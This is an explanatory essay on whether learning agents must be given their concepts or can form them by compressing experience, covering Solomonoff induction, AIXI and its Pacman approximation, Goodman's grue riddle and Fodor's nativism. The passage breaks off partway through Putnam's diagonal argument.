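# Must an inductive agent be given its concepts, or can they emerge from compressing its experience?

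## What the question is, and the ideas needed to follow it

Inductive learning means drawing general conclusions from particular observations, usually to predict what comes next. A learner must state its conclusions in some vocabulary of concepts. A physician, for example, uses concepts such as fever and infection. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a designer has to give an artificial agent its concepts before learning begins, or whether the agent can form them from its own record of what it did and what followed.

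*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a general learning program that played a version of the arcade game Pacman through a channel carrying only bits. In every cycle the program sent two bits, and the game sent back sixteen bits of observation and eight bits of reward. The two action bits encoded up, down, left and right. Four observation bits reported walls next to Pacman, four reported whether a ghost was in sight in each direction, and the other eight concerned food and power pills. The program had no information about what the bits meant, no map of the maze and no rules. It nevertheless learnt to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, though not to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill.

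If that program has a concept of a ghost, one could credit its designers, who reserved four bits for ghosts. The concept of "left" is harder to trace when no sensor reports it and no command produces it. In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) gave a learning agent control of a simulated robot with 29 sensor readings and two motor signals, all unlabelled. The agent moved at random for five minutes and measured how similarly each pair of sensors behaved. Twenty-three working distance sensors fell into one group, while a broken one, the battery gauge and the four compass elements stayed apart. The agent then placed similar sensors close together, found that two dimensions were enough, and recovered a ring with a gap at the broken sensor. By watching how readings shifted around that ring under different motor commands, it worked out two new controls,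 one for rotating and one for advancing. The raw signals drove the right and left treads, whereas turning left is one direction of the rotation control, which the agent derived from its own experience.

A similar approach may work for objects. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) reviews work by Modayil and Kuipers in which a robot formed object concepts by clustering percepts that stayed stable over time.

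### The interaction history and abstractions

At step t, each of these agents emits an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and, in most formal treatments, a reward. The agent sees the full interaction history, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) writes as a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … a_t e_t. A policy is a rule that maps each history to probabilities for the next action. An environment is a rule, hidden from the agent, that maps each history and the action just taken to probabilities for the next percept.

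An agent's history grows at every step, so the agent never meets the same complete history twice. To learn anything, it must treat some different histories as alike. An abstraction is a variable or category that gives many distinct histories or inputs the same value for some purpose. The Pacman program uses suffix trees to do this, sorting histories by their most recent bits. One small tree from the paper has three leaves, for histories that end in 1, 10 and 00. The string 1110 belongs to the 10 leaf, and the tree assigns a probability of 0.3 to the next bit being 1 after any string in that leaf.

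The distinctions an agent learns depend on what it uses them for. Utile Suffix Memory, an older algorithm that Veness and colleagues describe, splits a leaf only when the histories inside it differ in the reward they lead to. It can therefore treat two situations that look different but lead to the same reward as one, while an agent that predicts observations would need to separate them.

### Why prediction and compression are the same task

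Suppose a predictor assigns probability p to the bit that then arrives, and define its loss on that bit as -log2 p bits. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2, 2 bits when p is 1/4, and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the losses over a whole sequence add up to -log2 of the probability the predictor gave to the entire sequence, as Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction*.

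Arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, can use a predictor's probabilities to compress the sequence into a file at most about two bits longer than that total. Conversely, a code that encodes a sequence in L bits corresponds to assigning it a probability of 2^-L. Better prediction and shorter encoding are therefore equivalent.

Suppose a wall sensor gives a hundred readings, ninety 0s and ten 1s. A predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability needs 100 bits to encode them, and one that always gives 0 a probability of 0.9 needs about 47. If the 1s come only after a certain kind of history, a third predictor that detects that kind and gives the correct bit a probability of 0.99 every time needs only about 1.5 bits. Distinguishing between histories has then saved about 45 bits, and it shortens the total description if the agent can describe the distinction in fewer bits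 than that.

The length of an abstraction's description must therefore be counted too. Veness and colleagues encode a suffix tree by walking through it, writing 1 at each branching point and 0 at each leaf above the maximum depth. With a maximum depth of three, the three-leaf tree is encoded as 10100. This code is five bits long, so the tree starts with a weight of 2^-5, or 1/32, against competing trees.

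### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

The tree code can describe only trees. The most general code available is a programming language, and Kolmogorov complexity measures descriptions in that currency:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here x is a string, p is a program written in bits, ℓ(p) is the program's length, and U is a universal machine, a computer that can run every program. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random number of a thousand digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s. The random number has no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so its shortest program has to contain the digits themselves, which take about 3,300 bits. No algorithm computes K(x) for every string, and changing U changes K(x)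 by at most a constant that does not grow with x.

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to predict with all programs at once. The Solomonoff prior assigns to a string x the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ast} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The expression U(p) = x∗ means that U, running p, produces output that begins with x. Anything may follow x, and the program may run forever. The sum covers minimal programs, which no longer output x if any bits are removed from their end. The term 2^-ℓ(p) is the probability of writing p by flipping a fair coin for each bit, so M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when such coin flips supply its input.

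This set-up favours short programs even though all input strings of a given length are equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter explain this by padding short programs with extra bits to reach the full input length. Among the 1,024 ten-bit inputs, a three-bit program appears 128 times, once for each way of filling the remaining seven places, so its share is 1/8, or 2^-3. A ten-bit program appears once.

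The probability that symbol b follows the history x is M(xb)/M(x). Suppose that only two programs reproduce the history so far, a 10-bit program that continues with a 1 and a 12-bit program that continues with a 0. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.8. After each new observation, the learner only has to remove from the sum the programs that contradict it.

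Another form mixes probabilistic hypotheses ν, each with weight 2^-K(ν). *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two forms agree up to a multiplicative constant. Solomonoff's predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever some computable process generates the data, but no computer can calculate the predictions exactly.

### AIXI, an agent built on the same prior

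Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Marcus Hutter extended it in 2000 to an agent that acts, which Hutter named AIXI. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step k in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

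The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations o and rewards r, so it is a complete hypothesis about the environment. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the percepts received so far and then produce a particular imagined future. The bracket contains the total reward in that future, up to step m, when the agent's lifetime ends. The remaining sums average over the percepts that might arrive, and each "max" picks the best action at its step. Sums and maximisations alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action.

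AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under the same prior (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026), though it does not earn the most reward in every environment. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it is uncomputable. The Pacman program approximates AIXI by summing over suffix trees instead of all programs, and by sampling possible futures instead of examining them all.

AIXI's formula has no terms for objects, places or ghosts. Hutter (2012) writes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI stores its entire interaction history, and that any ontology it has is implicit in the short programs that account for that history.

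### Four things a designer can supply

Even if the formula doesn't mention ghosts, a designer still has a lot to choose. The designer can supply the interface, meaning the sensors, the actuators and the alphabet of codes. They can also supply the language of hypotheses, which fixes everything the agent can suppose, and the weights on those hypotheses before any data arrive. Finally, they can supply particular concepts, such as a ready-made variable for the distance to the nearest ghost.

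| Supplied in advance | AIXI (Hutter) | Pacman program (Veness and colleagues) | Simulated robot (Pierce and Kuipers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | any finite sets of actions and percepts | 2 bits out, 24 bits in | 2 motor signals out, 29 readings in |
| Language of hypotheses | all programs for U | suffix trees that reach back about 96 bits | features that a fixed set of rules can generate, and near-linear models of motor effects |
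| Weights | 2^-length of the program | 2^-length of the tree's code | no numerical weights; fixed tests select the features |
| Particular concepts | none | none beyond what the observation bits encode | nothing about this robot, but general notions such as image and motion |

The choice of hypothesis language can limit an agent severely. Ninety-six bits cover fewer than four cycles of Pacman, so the program's hypotheses cannot take anything earlier into account. Kim and Lee change the language in another way. Their agent has no hypotheses about the environment, only about the reward that will follow each action, and they prove that it can still come arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in the long run if its hypotheses include the correct one.

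Poorly chosen prior weights can harm an agent even when its language is universal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the "dogmatic prior", which gives so much weight to environments where leaving one fixed policy is permanently punished that AIXI may never try anything else.

When people speak of building knowledge into an agent, most mean giving it particular concepts. In work by Kuipers and Byun, the designers engineered every level of the robot's descriptive vocabulary by hand, and the robot learned only the layout of its surroundings. Pierce and Kuipers later replaced the lower levels with learned ones.

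Much of the disagreement about what is "built in" and what is "emergent" arises because people apply the words to different items among these four. Hutter wrote in 2009 that "All other concepts and phenomena attributed to intelligence are emergent", where "other" excludes the class of all computable hypotheses, the prior over them and the rule for choosing actions. The same paper also leaves someone to choose the sets of actions and percepts, the machine U and the lifetime m. The claim is therefore about particular concepts. It was also largely an expectation, since Hutter conceded in 2012 that most such claims were still unproven.

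Sterkenburg starts from the principle that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions. This principle concerns hypothesis languages and weights, and one can accept it and still agree with Hutter about ghosts. Pierce and Kuipers make both kinds of statement about a single agent. They say that it starts with no knowledge of what its sensors mean, and that its learning methods are themselves knowledge it has from the start.

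The interface causes the most confusion because it can supply concepts that nobody has explicitly listed. Hutter describes the Pacman program as learning without any domain knowledge. It was not given the rules of the game or the layout of the maze, but its observation bits already distinguished ghosts from walls and food. With a camera image, it would have had to learn those distinctions itself. *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018) objects to such preprocessing in robotics because it builds in the designer's intuition, which comes from human perception and may not suit a robot's sensors.

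Researchers take three positions on this question. On the presupposition view, every inductive method starts from a vocabulary its designer chose, and learning can only select and combine what that vocabulary allows. On the emergence view, an agent with an interface, a universal language of hypotheses and a preference for short ones will form whatever concepts help it compress its history. On the grounding view, due to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, symbols acquire meaning only through sensory contact with the things they name.

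## The case for emergence: compressing experience is enough

Kepler's laws of planetary motion illustrate the emergence view. They compress Tycho Brahe's long tables of measured planetary positions by using the concept of an ellipse, which appears nowhere in the tables. On this view, an agent that compressed its own experience well enough would arrive at concepts such as "object" or "left" in the same way.

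Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) first stated the idea mathematically. The paper sets out four models of induction, one of which weights sequences by program length, as the Solomonoff prior does. Solomonoff investigated the models informally and presented few rigorous results. The proof that the predictions converge followed in 1978.

### Learning a grammar from correct sentences

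In the second part of the 1964 paper, Solomonoff applied the method to phrase-structure grammars, which are sets of rules that build sentences out of categories of words. The learner receives only correct sentences, so the data can never refute a grammar that permits every string of words. Solomonoff therefore scored each grammar by multiplying its prior weight, which falls as the rules get longer, by the probability that the grammar gives to the observed sentences. A grammar that permits everything is short, but it spreads its probability over so many strings that each real sentence gets very little.

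A small invented language shows how compression produces categories. It has eight nouns and eight verbs, and every sentence is a noun, a verb and a noun. The learner sees only sixteen arbitrary symbols. A grammar that allows any word in any position takes almost no bits to state, but it needs 4 bits per word, or 12 per sentence. A second grammar divides the words into two classes, which takes 16 bits, and states the order of the classes, which might take another 20. It then needs only 3 bits per word, or 9 per sentence. The two grammars require the same total number of bits after twelve sentences. After a hundred, the total is 1,200 bits for the first grammar and 936 for the second. Listing the hundred sentences would also take 1,200 bits and would give the learner no basis for predicting the next one.

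Nobody gave the learner the categories of noun and verb. They are part of the best description because treating eight words as interchangeable saves 3 bits in every sentence. However, the designer of this example restricted hypotheses to word classes and rules of order. A universal language of hypotheses removes that restriction, since a grammar is only one kind of program.

### Hutter's list of ingredients

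Hutter extended the claim from predictors to agents. In 2009 he credited the ingredients of AIXI's formula to Occam, Epicurus, Turing, Bayes, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Bellman, and expected everything else about intelligence to emerge from those ingredients.

Three years later Hutter went through the abilities one by one. Planning is built into AIXI's formula, but Hutter expected AIXI to learn logical reasoning if it helps to collect reward. A robot controlled by AIXI would also have to learn vision, language and motor skills from scratch. It would need a teacher at first, since otherwise it would run out of battery.

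### The regret bound and the convergence theorem

The mathematical support for these expectations is an inequality with a two-line proof. Let ξ be a predictor that mixes hypotheses ν with prior weights w_ν. No term in the mixture is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x)\;\ge\; w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

Taking -log2 of both sides reverses the inequality:

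$$-\log_2 \xi(x)\;\le\; -\log_2 \nu(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_\nu}$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss on the sequence x, and the first term on the right is the total loss of ν. The difference is the mixture's regret, which is at most -log2 of the prior weight of ν for a sequence of any length, even if ν is the best hypothesis in hindsight. With Solomonoff's weights of 2^-K(ν), the bound is K(ν) bits. The inequality holds regardless of where the data come from.

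Over 10,000 readings from the earlier wall sensor, the predictor that always gives 0 a probability of 0.9 loses about 4,690 bits, while the hypothesis that detects when a 1 is due loses about 145. If describing that hypothesis takes 30 bits, a mixture that contains it loses at most about 175 bits. Even over a million readings, the mixture would lose at most 30 bits more than the hypothesis.

The convergence theorem adds the assumption that some computable environment μ generates the percepts. Write h_t for everything the agent knows just before percept x_t, including its latest action. Then

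$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x_t}\big(\xi(x_t\mid h_t)-\mu(x_t\mid h_t)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2$$

Veness and colleagues give the proof for an agent that acts. They apply the regret bound to μ itself, using natural logarithms, which turns K(μ) bits into K(μ) ln 2. They then average over the histories that μ can produce. The average regret splits into one term per step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the mixture's prediction is from the true probabilities. Each divergence is at least as large as the squared difference between the two predictions, so the squared differences cannot add up to more than K(μ) ln 2. Because their sum stays finite over infinitely many steps, the squared differences must shrink towards zero.

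For an environment with a 1,000-bit description, the limit is about 693. Each time the agent predicts a bit with a probability that is off by 0.1, it uses up 0.02 of this limit. The agent is therefore expected to make fewer than 35,000 errors of that size or larger, however long it runs.

The theorem covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes. It also depends on the mixture containing a good hypothesis. Veness and colleagues prove a more general version in which the limit increases by the divergence between the true environment and the best available hypothesis. If the mixture keeps predicting badly, none of its hypotheses is good.

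### What a missing concept costs

Suppose one learner's language has a built-in variable for the distance to the nearest ghost, and another's does not. A hypothesis that takes n bits to state with the variable takes about n + d bits without it, where d is the length of a program that defines the variable. The second learner's guarantee is weaker by about d bits over its whole lifetime.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, state an inequality that covers whole libraries of concepts. Let T be any machine, for instance one that comes with thousands of useful definitions, and let q be the string of ℓ(q) bits that makes the universal machine U imitate T. A predictor based on U gives every sequence at least 2^-ℓ(q) times the probability that a predictor based on T gives it. The learner without the library therefore loses at most ℓ(q) bits more than the learner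 with it, though ℓ(q) depends on the choice of U.

On this account, the hypotheses that use a concept have some weight from the start, and an agent discovers the concept when the data shift more weight onto them, without extending its language. Rathmanner and Hutter use this to answer the old objection that Bayes' rule gives no prior probability to a theory that somebody invents after seeing the evidence. A universal prior weights a theory by its length, no matter when somebody thinks of it. A theory that merely copies the evidence is at least as long as the shortest description of that evidence, so it gets very little weight if the evidence is complex.

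The same authors use an example to show why the learner has to learn a complicated pattern only once. An environment shows the same complicated picture over and over, and the shortest description of the picture takes about a million bits. Before the first showing, the bound on total errors is correspondingly large. After one showing, the bound on all future errors is very small, because a program that already has the picture in its history only needs to copy it.

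The cost can be calculated for a concept as basic as "neighbouring pixel". A camera produces black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, but a fault in the wiring has scrambled the 784 pixels by a fixed permutation that the agent does not know. Nearby points in the scene now appear at unrelated places in the data. The agent can recover the layout with a hypothesis that first undoes the permutation and then predicts the image in the ordinary way. There are 784! possible permutations, so naming one of them takes

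$$\log_2(784!)\approx 6{,}400 \text{ bits}$$

A raw image takes 784 bits, so describing the missing layout takes about as many bits as eight raw images. Suppose that a predictor with the correct layout can halve the size of each image, saving 392 bits. Within seventeen images, the scrambled learner then saves more bits than it needs to describe the layout. Spread over 10,000 images, the layout adds about 0.64 bits per image.

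This calculation counts data but not computation. The number of permutations has 1,931 digits, so no computer could test them one by one. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability* (2009), nevertheless held that the incomputability of his method "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Shortcuts can help. Pierce and Kuipers's robot, for example, recovered the layout of its sensors by comparing them in pairs, and 784 pixels form only about 307,000 pairs. But the robot's designers supplied that procedure, whereas the theorem assumes a learner with unlimited computing time.

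### MC-AIXI-CTW, a working approximation

The first substantial practical test was the Pacman program, MC-AIXI-CTW. MC stands for Monte-Carlo sampling, and CTW for context tree weighting, the algorithm it uses to average over suffix trees. Veness and colleagues published the journal version in 2011, with results for Pacman and eight smaller games.

As in Pacman, the designers did not give the agent the rules or the meaning of the observation bits. They did give it the number of bits in each action, observation and reward, and the numerical value of each reward. They also adjusted some settings for each game, including how many recent bits the trees could use (32 to 96), how many cycles ahead the agent planned (2 to 12) and how quickly it stopped exploring at random.

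| Game | What the agent has to work out | Cycles of experience | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | which of several identical-looking cells it is in | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | the opponent's habit | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| 4 × 4 grid | its position, when every observation is the same | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tiger | which door hides a tiger, from sounds that are right 85% of the time | 25,000 | 1.12 |
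| Tic-tac-toe | the rules, against an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | how to bet without seeing the opponent's card | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

These results were close to the best possible. The agent also matched or beat two other general learning programs on all eight small games. On Pacman, which has about 10^60 underlying states and no known best strategy, it kept improving as its experience and planning time increased.

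Rock-paper-scissors is the clearest case of an abstraction that nobody supplied. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. No single observation shows that the opponent has just won with rock, so the agent has to combine the bits for "rock" with the reward bits for a loss. A branch of a suffix tree can represent that combination. The highest possible average reward against this opponent is 0.25. To reach it, the agent must play scissors whenever the opponent is unpredictable. It then loses to rock a third of the time, but after each of these losses it can win the next round with paper.

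In the 4 × 4 grid, the agent's observations never vary, so it has to infer its position from its own actions. The reward lies in the bottom right corner. If the agent has moved right several times without reward, it is probably at the right-hand edge, and moving down becomes more promising. It is therefore useful for the agent to distinguish between histories of movement.

The suffix trees also build in strong assumptions. The program uses a separate tree for each bit of a percept, so the start of each percept and the position of each bit are built in. A tree reads the history backward from the latest bit and can reach an older bit only by branching on all the newer ones. If the next bit copies the one ten places back, a program can state the rule in one short line, but a suffix tree needs a leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations of the last ten bits. When the maximum depth is greater than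 ten, encoding this tree takes 2,047 bits. The agent must also learn a separate probability at every leaf, which adds roughly another 4,400 bits by the time it has visited each leaf a hundred times.

The regret bound still holds for suffix trees, but the best tree may be enormous or predict poorly. Veness and colleagues conceded that it was unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound. They suggested replacing the most recent bits with the answers to any chosen set of yes-or-no questions about the history. This would allow much smaller trees if a person or another algorithm first chose suitable questions. The experiments therefore support emergence for distinctions that a modest suffix tree can express, while only the theorem supports the claim about universal languages.

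### Sutton's argument from the history of AI

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, defends a similar position in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, drawing on the history of research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in each field began by building their own understanding of the subject into their systems. This helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning overtook those systems as computers became faster. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex for designers to write down, and advised them to stop building in simple accounts of space, objects, other agents and symmetries, and to build in only methods that let an agent discover such things.

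The history gives good reason to distrust hand-made concepts, but the successful systems had some knowledge built in. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the rules of chess and an evaluation function that experts had helped to tune. Sutton himself noted that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in an image. Convolution relies on the designer knowing which pixels are neighbours, so a network that uses it would lose this advantage on the scrambled camera.

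Sutton's more recent proposals concern when an agent should form its concepts. He distinguishes design time, when engineers build the agent, from run time, when the agent is living in its environment. The world is far larger than any agent, so engineers cannot foresee which concepts it will need, and Sutton wants the agent to keep making new ones at run time. In talks in 2025 he presented an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", that would do this in five steps:

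1. The agent constructs a new feature from its experience, such as a signal that is active when a door is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature active.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, that accomplishes the subtask.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
5. It uses the model to plan in larger steps, and keeps the features that prove useful.

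OaK selects concepts for their usefulness in planning, while Solomonoff's method weights hypotheses by their length and fit to the data. These standards can conflict. Representing a rarely used door may save few bits in a description of the whole history, even if that door is the only way to a large reward. OaK was still a proposal when Sutton presented it, and he acknowledged that it needed better methods for generating features and for keeping neural networks able to learn over a long life.

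AIXI has no comparable steps for making a concept, and any ontology it has stays implicit in its programs. The regret bound limits how badly these programs predict but does not require a separate part that represents a ghost or a door. Hutter acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had yet explored how short-term, long-term, relational or hierarchical memory would emerge from compression.

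## The case for presupposition: every inductive method starts from a vocabulary

The regret bound guarantees that a learner's loss will be small if some hypothesis in its mixture is short and predicts well. A hypothesis's length depends on the language used to express it, and somebody has to choose that language before any data arrive. Defenders of the presupposition view argue that this choice determines which concepts the learner can have, or at least which ones it will favour.

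### Goodman's new riddle of induction

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known argument of this kind in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture published in 1955. Suppose that every emerald examined before a certain date t is green. These observations appear to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald in the sample is therefore also grue, so the same observations appear to support equally the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. Under this hypothesis, the emeralds first examined after t will be blue, though no emerald changes colour.

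Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is more artificial than "green". He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". Each pair of words needs a date when it is defined in terms of the other pair.

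The problem also affects predictions about things other than emeralds. Suppose "emerose" applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far is grue, so the same sample would support the prediction that those roses will be blue. Goodman remarked, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere". He later wrote that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the right logical form (Goodman 1984).

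Description lengths make the problem precise. Suppose that a language with a word for green states the green hypothesis in 20 bits and the grue hypothesis in 35, because the latter has to mention a date and a second colour. Both hypotheses give probability 1 to every observation before t, so the odds between them depend only on their prior weights:

$$\frac{P(\text{green}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{grue}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{2^{-20}\times 1}{2^{-35}\times 1}=2^{15}=32{,}768$$

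These odds are the same whether we have observed ten emeralds or ten million. In a language whose basic words are grue and bleen, the two lengths swap, and the odds become 32,768 to 1 in favour of grue.

Suppose the first emerald observed after t is green. The learner with the ordinary language loses almost nothing. The learner with the grue language gave this a probability of about 2^-15, so it loses 15 bits. The observation also refutes the grue hypothesis, and from then on both learners predict correctly. A different language could cause more mistakes, but each additional one made with the same confidence would make the green hypothesis another 15 bits longer. A language that caused a hundred such mistakes would need about 1,520 bits to state that hypothesis.

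The emergence view's best reply to Goodman is that a bad vocabulary adds only a fixed number of bits to the description length, and the evidence corrects it. But the number of bits doesn't measure how much is at stake in a particular prediction. If an agent has to bet everything on the color of the first emerald after t, its vocabulary determines the bet, because no earlier observation could distinguish green from grue. In 2009, Hutter still listed grue among the problems in universal induction that needed more detailed study.

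### Are "green" and "grue" really symmetrical?

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the symmetry between green and grue, on which the riddle rests, holds only in contrived cases, such as when someone rewrites the whole of science in grue-like terms. The two versions of science may then be two notations for the same facts, like two coordinate systems for the same space, and no method of induction should have to choose between them. In ordinary cases, some facts distinguish green from grue, and a method of induction can use them.

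Measurement may supply one such fact. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) starts from the principle that a single direct measurement gives a central value and one convex region of error around it, with no gaps. Suppose someone measures an emerald's colour very close to t, with a clock that may be slightly off. The result is a narrow band of green and a short interval of time that includes t. In terms of grue and bleen, this region splits in two, since the stone is grue if the moment was before t and bleen if it was after. The instruments therefore measured colour and time, and one calculates grue from them. A theory that treats grue as directly measurable must either accept larger errors or add a new measurable quantity, which makes it more complex.

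For an artificial agent, this reply implies that the preference for green comes from the interface rather than the language. A camera responds to wavelength in the same way on every date. If it sends the code 01 for green and 10 for blue, the green hypothesis is a program that prints 01 forever, while the grue hypothesis is a program that prints 01 until step t and 10 afterwards. The second program is shorter only on a machine that already has t built into its instructions. The designer still has to choose to install a camera, but doesn't have to supply a concept of green.

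Another reply does not depend on vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) compares two rules for making conjectures, assuming that either all emeralds are green or they switch to blue at some unknown date. The natural rule conjectures "green" until a blue emerald appears, then adopts the grue hypothesis with that date. The gruesome rule always conjectures the next switching date that the evidence still allows. If all emeralds are green, the gruesome rule keeps postponing the date and never reaches the truth. The natural rule reaches the truth in every case, and a speaker of the grue language would have to agree. However, this result depends on which colour sequences are possible. Under some other sets of possibilities, the same analysis favours conjecturing grue after a run of green emeralds, so the learner still needs an assumption about the world.

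Goodman's own solution was to prefer words with a better record of use in past predictions, which he called entrenchment (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nelson Goodman*). *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) offers an evolutionary reading, in which green things look alike to us because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. If so, evolution built the category into us. A new artificial agent has no such record, so it would have to inherit ours or start from something else. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that concepts defined "against the grain of the world" make the world harder to describe and lead to wrong predictions. An agent could therefore discover that its vocabulary is bad, but only after its predictions had failed.

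### Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a new concept

Goodman's riddle concerns which concepts a learner prefers. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 onward that learning cannot give anyone a fundamentally new concept in the first place. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, reconstruct the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against examples.
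2. A learner can form only those hypotheses that its internal language can express.
3. The correct hypothesis expresses the content of the concept.
4. The learner could therefore express the concept before it learned anything.

In a typical experiment, people see shapes of different sizes and colours and have to work out which are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. A learner who already has the concepts "small", "red" and "or" can combine them and find that the combination fits the examples. On Fodor's account, this learner has acquired a belief about an existing concept, which he called belief fixation. If "dax" were a primitive concept, one that no combination of existing concepts could express, the learner could never have formed the right hypothesis.

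The argument also applies to statistical learners. A Bayesian learner shifts probability among hypotheses that had some probability from the start. Training a neural network changes the strengths of its connections, but its architecture determines in advance which functions it can compute. Fodor went further in 1981 and argued that nearly all concepts with a single-word name are innate, including the concept of a carburettor.

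Yet learning clearly changes something. The psychologist Susan Carey has studied how children master the concept of natural number, which takes them years. Rule and Piantadosi distinguish what a mind's language can express in principle from what the mind can express in practice, with limited memory and time. They think people probably can't gain expressive power in principle, because a language that can express every computation is already as powerful as any other. In practice, people gain a great deal by building new concepts out of old ones. In one model of how children learn words, the learner starts with primitives such as "cause", "go" and "up", and builds "x lifts y" as "x causes y to go up".

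The practical difference can be enormous. Suppose a learner tries out programs in order of length, a million per second. A concept takes 40 bits to define, and a useful hypothesis adds 10 bits to that definition. To find the hypothesis from scratch, the learner may have to try about 2^50 programs, which takes around 36 years. If it has already built the concept and stored it under a 5-bit name, the language can still express only the same things, but the hypothesis now takes 15 bits, and the learner can try all 2^15 programs in about 0.03 seconds.

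Fodor allowed for something similar in 1981. He suggested that a complex concept might at first exist only as a hypothesis, and that memory, perception and reasoning could use it only after belief fixation. On that account, people do learn complex concepts, but by 2008 he denied even that.

A universal language contains every computable concept in the sense that some program expresses each one, and learning cannot add to that set. Fodor was right about this, and his point matters for agents with weaker languages. The Pacman program could never form a concept that depends on events beyond the reach of its suffix trees, however long it played. But a universal language contains "ghost", "grue" and countless useless concepts in the same sense, much as an alphabet contains every book, and its designer need not have thought of ghosts. Only the data can explain why the agent uses one of these concepts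 and ignores the others, so the concept is still emergent.

The distinction between expressing a concept and constructing it does not apply well to every learner, though. Rule and Piantadosi name Solomonoff's and Hutter's systems among those in which concept learning is commonplace. In their ideal form, these systems construct nothing, because they only shift weight among programs that were in the mixture from the start. This is belief fixation on an immense scale. The distinction applies much better to a learner with limited resources. Many practical programs draw hypotheses at random, as Rule and Piantadosi note, and such a program has to represent only those it draws.

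### No-free-lunch results

Even a learner that can express everything has to favour some hypotheses over others. The no-free-lunch theorems support this claim. For example, any predictor that guesses the last bit of every ten-bit sequence from the first nine will be right for exactly 512 of the 1,024 sequences. Each nine-bit beginning belongs to two sequences, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other.

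This calculation gives every sequence equal weight, which is itself a strong assumption. Most of these sequences have no pattern. A compressor can shorten fewer than one in a thousand sequences of any given length by more than ten bits. Solomonoff's prior gives those few sequences much more weight, which is why Rathmanner and Hutter say that universal induction only appears to contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg notes that the theorems depend on the exact learning problem and the definition of success, and that some weak definitions of success allow a free lunch. But a preference for compressible sequences is an inductive bias. It might count as a universal one if it led to success on every pattern a computer could produce.

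### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam held that a universal method of induction should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. In 1963, criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction, he proved that no method can meet both requirements. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof.

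Let p be any computable predictor, and build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, run p on the bits so far and see what probabilities it gives to 0 and 1. They add up to 1, so at least one of them is no greater than 1/2. Make that bit the next one in the sequence:

$$\text{choose } x_{t+1} \text{ so that } p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1\ldots x_t)\le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

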